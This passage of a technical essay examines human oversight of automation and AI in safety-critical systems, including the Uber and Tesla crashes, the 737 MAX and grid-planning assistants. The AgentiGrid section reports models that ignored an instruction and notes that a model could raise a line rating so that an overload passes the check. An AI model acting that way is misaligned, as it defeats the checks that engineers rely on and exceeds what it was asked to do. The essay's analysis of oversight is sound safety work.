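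The trade-off looked much sharper when the added automation began to choose actions instead of only helping people understand the situation. In six experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the research group of one of the meta-analysis's authors, so the −0.90 is weak support for the common advice to keep people involved in choosing actions.

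Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that 14 of the 18 experiments used students and that the few with professionals show little sign of the trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and performance during failures did not get worse.

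Wickens and colleagues reply that the study didn't test a failure of automation. The automation guided crews through a procedure, and it kept working when a simulated plant valve failed. They also object that the awareness test had operators identify the important readings rather than report their values, that each condition had only eight crews, and that operators reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased. These are good objections, but they only remove evidence against the lumberjack effect. The effect has reasonable support among novices doing simple tasks, and nobody has properly tested it with trained crews whose automation breaks down.

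### Emergency procedures in a nuclear plant

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared three ways of guiding an operator through a burst tube in a steam generator, a fault that can release radioactive coolant. Twenty students, most of them men and none with experience of running a plant, used all three in random order after three hours of training:

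- Paper procedures left the operator to find every reading and control.
- Electronic procedures showed the same pages on a screen, with links between them and to the controls.
- Computer-based procedures also displayed the readings and equipment needed for each step.

The computer-based procedures gave the best performance, 21.9 points above paper, and the lowest mental load. But when the researchers froze the simulation and asked about the plant, people using them scored 0.165 lower than with paper, on a measure based on the share of correct answers. They were worse at noticing the state of the equipment and predicting what would happen next, but their understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly. Qing and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the screen where the software had gathered the information and neglected the other three screens.

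The procedures never failed, so the experiment found a loss of awareness but did not test whether that loss would have impaired a takeover. The participants also worked alone, while a real control room has a crew.

More automation can make an operator's work harder. In simulator studies for the US nuclear regulator, reported in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared software that acted only after the operator agreed with software that acted unless the operator objected. This is close to the difference between a person in the loop and one on the loop. The more automatic version sped up some responses, but in some scenarios it made people feel more rushed and raised their workload, particularly on simpler tasks.

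### The Uber test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The operator in the driver's seat had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes, well under the half hour or so that Bainbridge gave as the limit for watching effectively when little happens.

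Smart Cities Dive reports from the investigation that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", so it could not predict her path. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, and the car alerted the operator one second after recognising the emergency, 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles per hour, the car covered less than 4 m in that time.

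NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. At that speed, a car covers about 100 m in 5.6 seconds and needs 27 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Someone who saw Herzberg when the sensors detected her would have had about four seconds to start braking, though at night a person would probably have seen her later. The operator was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019).

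NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and too little protection against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company could review its operators' behavior but rarely did. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking, without relying on the operator, more than four seconds before the impact.

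### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In April 2024 the US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 it had been visible for at least five seconds. Five seconds is longer than most average takeover times in simulators, so slow reactions alone are unlikely to explain these 59 crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, given how little it required of them.

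Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added warnings and temporarily blocked drivers who repeatedly ignored them from using Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing further crashes and its own tests of updated cars. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By May, NHTSA had counted 20 crashes involving cars with the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but measuring how much it helped would require comparing crash rates per mile driven on Autopilot, on similar roads, before and after the update.

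### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. When its software is uncertain, for example about whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a person in an office and then continue driving itself. This form of deferral avoids the three-second takeover because the car must handle urgent hazards alone and can usually wait for an answer.

Waiting for a human response becomes a problem when many cars request one at once. In December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

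In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Suppose each car sent one request an hour, and each answer took 30 seconds. That would keep 25 of the 70 assistants busy. If a power cut raised the rate to four requests an hour, the cars would send 12,000 in an hour, and the assistants could answer only 8,400. After an hour 3,600 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 26 minutes. Planners who base staffing on ordinary days miss this risk because they treat the cars' requests as independent of each other.

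### Successful interventions that nobody counts

The Uber and Autopilot investigations show how supervision can fail, but they cannot show how often it works, because investigators study crashes, in which supervision failed. If drivers missed 200 of the hazards that the automation also missed, they might have caught 80 percent of 1,000 such hazards or 99.98 percent of a million.

Logs of interventions don't record whether each intervention was needed. A test driver who takes the wheel may have prevented a crash, or may have interrupted a car that was about to brake anyway. Engineers can replay the situation in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done, but the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy. Similarly, when a company publishes only its number of requests for remote help, readers can't tell how many of the answers prevented harm and how many were wrong.

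### Countermeasures

Some failures develop within a few seconds, too fast for any supervisor to respond. For these, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and wrote that the process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A backup controller can provide this response if engineers can specify a safe action in advance. For slower failures, several measures can make supervision more reliable.

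Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is paying attention. A steering-wheel sensor can register a hand and a camera can follow the driver's eyes, but neither can detect whether the driver has understood what they see. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed evidence on how drivers behave with partial automation, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more. The crashes after Tesla's recall suggest that adding warnings is not enough, but they do not show how well a strict camera-based system would work.

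Practice without automation is meant to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies instead of responses to particular faults. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested frequent switching between manual and automated control. Participants worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten, and then returned to manual control, four times. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned, but ten minutes is far too short for skills to fade, so the study does not show how much practice an operator needs over months or years.

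Planted faults give supervisors something to find, as when airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. People detect failures better when the automation's reliability alternates, which gives some indirect support for making automation less predictable. But Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A safer method is to show the supervisor a false fault while the real control system keeps working correctly, and to reveal the test as soon as they respond. The test must never distract from a real fault. Planted faults also provide a known total, which crash records lack, so a miss rate can be calculated. If supervisors miss 15 of 300 planted faults, their miss rate for that kind of fault is about 5 percent, though they may do worse on faults the designers did not imagine.

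Giving each supervisor fewer systems reduces the chance that two need help at once. Suppose each vehicle needs attention 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. When one of ten vehicles needs help, there is a 9 percent chance that at least one of the others does too. With 40 vehicles, the chance is 32 percent. People who had only gauges to watch also detected problems efficiently, which favours a lighter load. But the Uber operator supervised only one car, and a person with too little to do may become distracted.

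## Physical checks and human review in one system

Engineers can combine the two safeguards by having software check a model's output against physical limits and a person approve or reject whatever passes. In theory, this makes a system far more reliable, provided the safeguards fail independently, because the share of errors that both miss is then the product of the shares that each misses.

### How the miss rates multiply

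Suppose a model makes one error in every 1,000 cases, a physical check misses 10 percent of those errors, and a human reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors that get past the check. In 100,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors. The check misses 10 of them and the reviewer misses 3 of those 10, so the error rate of the whole system is 3 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 errors come from a faulty sensor whose readings mislead both the check and the person. All 10 get through. Of the other 90 errors, the check misses 9 and the person misses 2.7 of those, which brings the total to 12.7 in 100,000. In general, if the model errs at rate $e$, a share $c$ of its errors defeats both safeguards for the same reason, and the check and the person miss shares $m_p$ and $m_h$ of the rest, the system's error rate is

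$$P=e\left[c+(1-c)\,m_p\,m_h\right]$$

Engineers call one cause that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Once it is present, improving the safeguards themselves achieves little:

| System | Errors that get through per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 3.0 |
| 10% of errors mislead both safeguards | 12.7 |
| Same, but the person misses 15% instead of 30% | 11.4 |
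| Same, with a further check that misses 10% but uses the same sensor | 10.3 |
| Same, with a second sensor that exposes half of the sensor faults | 7.9 |

Testing each safeguard separately does not reveal the problem. With the sensor faults included, the check misses 19 of the 100 errors, and a person working without the check would miss 37. An analyst who measured both miss rates correctly and multiplied them would expect about 7 errors in 100,000 to get past both safeguards, instead of the correct 12.7. Without evidence on how far the misses overlap, the analyst can claim only that the pair lets through at most 19 errors in 100,000, the number that the better safeguard would miss alone.

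Misses can also overlap without any shared fault, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of the model's errors are easy to see and half are hard. The check misses 2 percent of the easy errors and 18 percent of the hard ones, and the person misses 10 percent and 50 percent. The average miss rates are still 10 percent for the check and 30 percent for the person, but 4.6 errors in 100,000 get through both instead of 3.

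A good check also leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to catch. In the independent case, only about one in 10,000 outputs that reach the reviewer is wrong. The review therefore adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer wrongly changes more than about one in 14,000 correct outputs.

### What physical checks and people share

Common causes are easy to overlook because a solver and an operator seem so different. In practice they often depend on the same things:

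- *Sensors.* If a flow meter sticks at its last value, the software's mass balance and the operator's trend chart both use the stuck value.
- *The textbook model.* An engineer who checks a transformer's computed temperature with a standard formula repeats every simplification that the formula and the software have in common. The two results then agree whether or not they are right.
- *The display.* Operators usually see the result of the check and the state of the plant on the same screen. If the screen freezes, both look normal.
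- *Each other's approval.* A green tick beside a proposal can encourage automation bias. If the tick raises the share of errors that the person misses from 30 to 60 percent, the rate for otherwise independent safeguards doubles to 6 in 100,000. Engineers may also accept looser limits in the software because they expect a person to review the result.

Task wording can also produce common-cause failures. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in 8 to 53 percent of cases. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, and one leading model in the wider study was largely unaffected.

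Shin argues that such omissions can compound with an overseer's complacency, but the experiments tested only models. This is plausible in a control room, where an operator who asks about one valve will probably think only about that valve when reading the answer. In a trial with 24 scenarios, a second process with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding, which suggests asking the reviewer a broader question than the model was asked.

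### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The software involved, a function called MCAS, used fixed rules and no machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, Indonesian investigators found that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control. The investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond among the contributing factors.

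The pilots were the second safeguard, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that they would recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down movement. According to the NTSB's safety recommendations of September 2019, Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering the movement alone, without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They had to find the real problem among these alarms, so the fault that caused the movement also made it harder for them to counter it.

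The assumed pilot response also made relying on a single sensor look acceptable. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could cause that activation. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off when they disagree.

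*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper on AI in nuclear plants, cites the accidents as a warning against trusting technology without taking people into account. The official findings point to a narrower mistake by Boeing, which took the pilots into account but did not test them under the fault they would face.

### Power-grid assistants that a solver checks

The most direct recent attempts to combine physical checks with human review are assistants for power-grid studies. A language model turns an engineer's request into commands for a power-flow solver, a conventional program that computes voltages and line flows from the laws of electricity. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) calls such an assistant "solver-grounded" if trusted tools verify its final answer, and assigns the physical calculation entirely to those tools. Engineers still check whether the solver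 finished properly, whether voltages and flows are within limits, and whether the input assumptions were right.

Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, describe an assistant of this kind called AgentiGrid. It repeats four steps:

1. The language model proposes a change, such as a new output for a generator.
2. Software with fixed rules rejects commands that are invalid for the network and applies the others to a copy of the network data.
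3. A solver computes the result, and the software compares it with the network's limits.
4. The model receives a short summary of the result and chooses the next change.

An engineer can add instructions while the search is running. Konjicija and Peleš tested four language models on three tasks each, using an artificial network with 200 connection points. All 12 searches ran to completion, but a sample this small is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent.

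One task was to cut generation costs by adjusting the generators' output, although the starting point was already economical. Two models correctly reported finding no improvement. The other two ignored the instruction and cut costs by 35 and 37 percent by changing which generators were running. A solver can show that such a plan is physically feasible, but not that it does what was asked. An engineer could catch this error, especially one who knew that a particular generator had to stay on for reasons missing from the data. Physical checks and human review should therefore complement each other well when the error is a misunderstood request.

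Another task was to find the line failures that would do the most harm. Three models found a failure that left the network with no feasible operating state, but the fourth reported none. The solver tests only the failures that the model selects, so its calculations can all be correct while the conclusion is incomplete. A reviewer would have to notice which lines had not been tested. A simple program that tests every line would be more dependable than either the solver check or human review.

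AgentiGrid's commands also let the language model change voltage limits and line ratings, and the software then checks the result against the changed values. This is useful in a planning study of what a stronger line would achieve. In daily operation, however, a model could make an overloaded line pass the check by raising the line's rating in the software, without any change to the physical line. Designers would have to lock the limits to prevent this.

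The French grid operator RTE plans to involve its engineers more closely. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes a workflow in which an AI assistant writes a plan and waits for the engineer's approval. It asks for approval again whenever the study enters a new round of actions. A large study produces more results than a language model can process, so the software filters and summarises them and provides the details on request. If the engineer reads only the summary, a filtering error that hides a problem from the model also hides it from the engineer. The assistant has completed preliminary studies on test networks and networks of realistic size. Picault and Goubet still plan to run quantitative benchmarks and user studies.

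*Grid-Mind* (2026) assesses what happens when a new power plant or large consumer connects to the grid. It is the only system in its own comparison that combines a language model with real solvers at several levels of detail and with physics-based checks for violations. The comparison covers the systems' features but does not measure how many errors each safeguard catches.

No trial of a grid assistant appears to have separated the effect of the solver from that of the operator. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review from November 2026, leaves the underlying questions to future research: when experts need to intervene, and whether the cost of human checking falls in practice. The gap extends beyond power grids. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found limited run-time monitoring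 and inadequate human oversight in all four fields they surveyed, including vehicles and communication networks. The formaldehyde-plant experiment did not separate the effect of the physical check from that of the operator either, because everyone who received AI advice also had the built-in check.

A suitable trial would have four groups: no safeguard, the solver check alone, the operator alone, and both. The researchers would plant the same errors in each group, including stuck sensors, wrong line ratings and untested failures. With 200 planted errors and the miss rates from the opening example, about 6 errors would get past both safeguards if the safeguards were independent. About 25 would if a tenth of the errors defeated both. A trial of this size could detect the overlap if faults that defeat both safeguards were about as common among the planted errors as they are in service.

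### What European law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and the organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act requires awareness of the bias but does not regulate the bias itself. The duty falls on providers, although working conditions that only the organisation using the system controls also contribute to the bias. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

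Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so a system may comply fully even if its operator misses 30 percent of the model's errors. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of how much risk reduction to credit to the operator in a safety case.

The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Aircraft and machinery come under their own legislation. New aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account, and the Commission must add matching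 requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The regulation also narrows the meaning of a safety component. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency do not count. Picault and Goubet assume that the Act requires human oversight of AI in grid studies, but a tool that only helps engineers prepare them may now fall outside the high-risk rules. If operators come to rely on such a tool to find dangerous overloads, its omissions matter as much as those of a declared safety component, however the provider describes it.

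Providers who follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems is ready, and the others are still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would bring the legal duty closer to something engineers can test.

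### What aviation guidance allows

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to specifying credit, the reduction in risk attributed to a safeguard in a safety case. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA accepts that developers may be unable to fully explain a learned component or show that its training was adequate. It allows an additional layer of protection to make up for part of that gap. The main example is a run-time monitor that hands over to a traditional backup.

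EASA attaches two conditions to the extra layer, both consistent with the independence calculation. The developer must include the layer in the safety assessment, which may lead to requirements that it be independent of the learned component. The developer also cannot use the layer to make up for a poor safety assessment or weak information security. A developer who adds a monitor therefore still has to search for common causes of failure.

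EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS would have done badly on that question. EASA also proposes that a software tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If people rely on the output without such verification, EASA proposes qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, a solver that accepts line ratings from the assistant it is checking would hardly count as independent.

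The guidance is still being developed and not yet binding. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second rulemaking proposal will connect the general AI requirements to existing aviation rules.

### Nuclear and functional-safety limits

Nuclear regulators have long limited how far developers of a safety case may multiply small probabilities. In its safety assessment principles, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says that claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, and that complex or novel systems may need a worse figure. If two protection systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplication gives one failure of both in a million, but under this principle developers could generally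 claim no better than one in 100,000. The limit reflects doubt about the analysis as well as the equipment, since nobody can be sure they have found every shared cause.

In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint considerations on AI. These set out principles within the existing safety framework but do not assign a fixed amount of credit. Bye, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, expects the same methods of risk analysis to apply whatever the technology. A learned controller with limited inputs and outputs can be tested for its intended use, but a language model in the control room is harder to justify. Developers may be content with 94 percent correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

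Under IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard that defines the SILs, engineers account for common causes by estimating the share of a component's failures that would affect all its duplicates at once and including it in the calculation. This was one of the corrections that lowered the risk reduction factor in The 61508 Association's overpressure example from 777 to 295. The method was developed for hardware such as valves and transmitters, and it does not provide a score for the overlap between the failures of a neural network, a solver and an operator.

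The 2024 technical report by ISO and IEC on functional safety and AI classifies applications by how directly the AI affects a safety function and by whether existing safety standards, or additional known methods, can cover the technology. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a developer who follows it still has to justify every number in the safety case.

### Resting the safety case on conventional protection

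All this makes it attractive to base as little of the safety claim as possible on the AI. Bye describes designs in which the claim rests on traditional systems that work in parallel with the AI. For example, a learned controller might run a chemical process alongside a separate overpressure protection system that reduces the risk by a factor of 295. If the controller lets the pressure rise too far once a year, the protection system fails to stop it about once in 295 years. As with a run-time monitor, this reduces the testing that the controller needs, in this example from about 885 failure-free plant-years to three.

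The design still depends on how often the AI controller causes demands on the protection. At least while demands are rare, ten times as many make overpressure ten times as frequent. The protection also needs its own sensors, valves and power supply. If it shares a pressure transmitter with the controller, a stuck reading can both cause the demand and prevent the response, much as one sensor fault did on the 737 MAX. But engineers can analyse a simple shutdown circuit completely, which they cannot do for a large neural network or an operator's attention.

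The objection is that this approach limits AI to tasks that conventional equipment can already make safe. A pressure limit is easy to state, and a barrier function can enforce a minimum distance, but no simple formula can recognise a pedestrian at night or a crack in a photograph of a weld. EASA notes that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. Operators have little reason to install them if the safety case gives them no credit. The approach may also hold AI to a higher standard than human inspectors. In the FHWA study, inspectors reported weld cracks only 3.9 percent of the time, yet bridge owners rely on visual inspection. A model that found half of the cracks would be a large improvement but would still fall far short of any SIL.

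Part of the disagreement goes away if engineers treat adding a safeguard differently from replacing one. A bridge owner could add the crack detector to the existing inspections without making any claim about its reliability. The main risks would be false alarms and inspectors looking less carefully when the model finds nothing, and the owner could measure both. To use the model to justify halving the number of inspections, the owner would need evidence that it is reliable. For example, claiming that it misses no more than one crack in ten would require a test in which it detected about 30 representative cracks without a miss. Before multiplying that miss rate by the inspectors' to estimate how often both would miss a crack, the owner would also have to test the model and the inspectors on the same cracks and count those that both missed.
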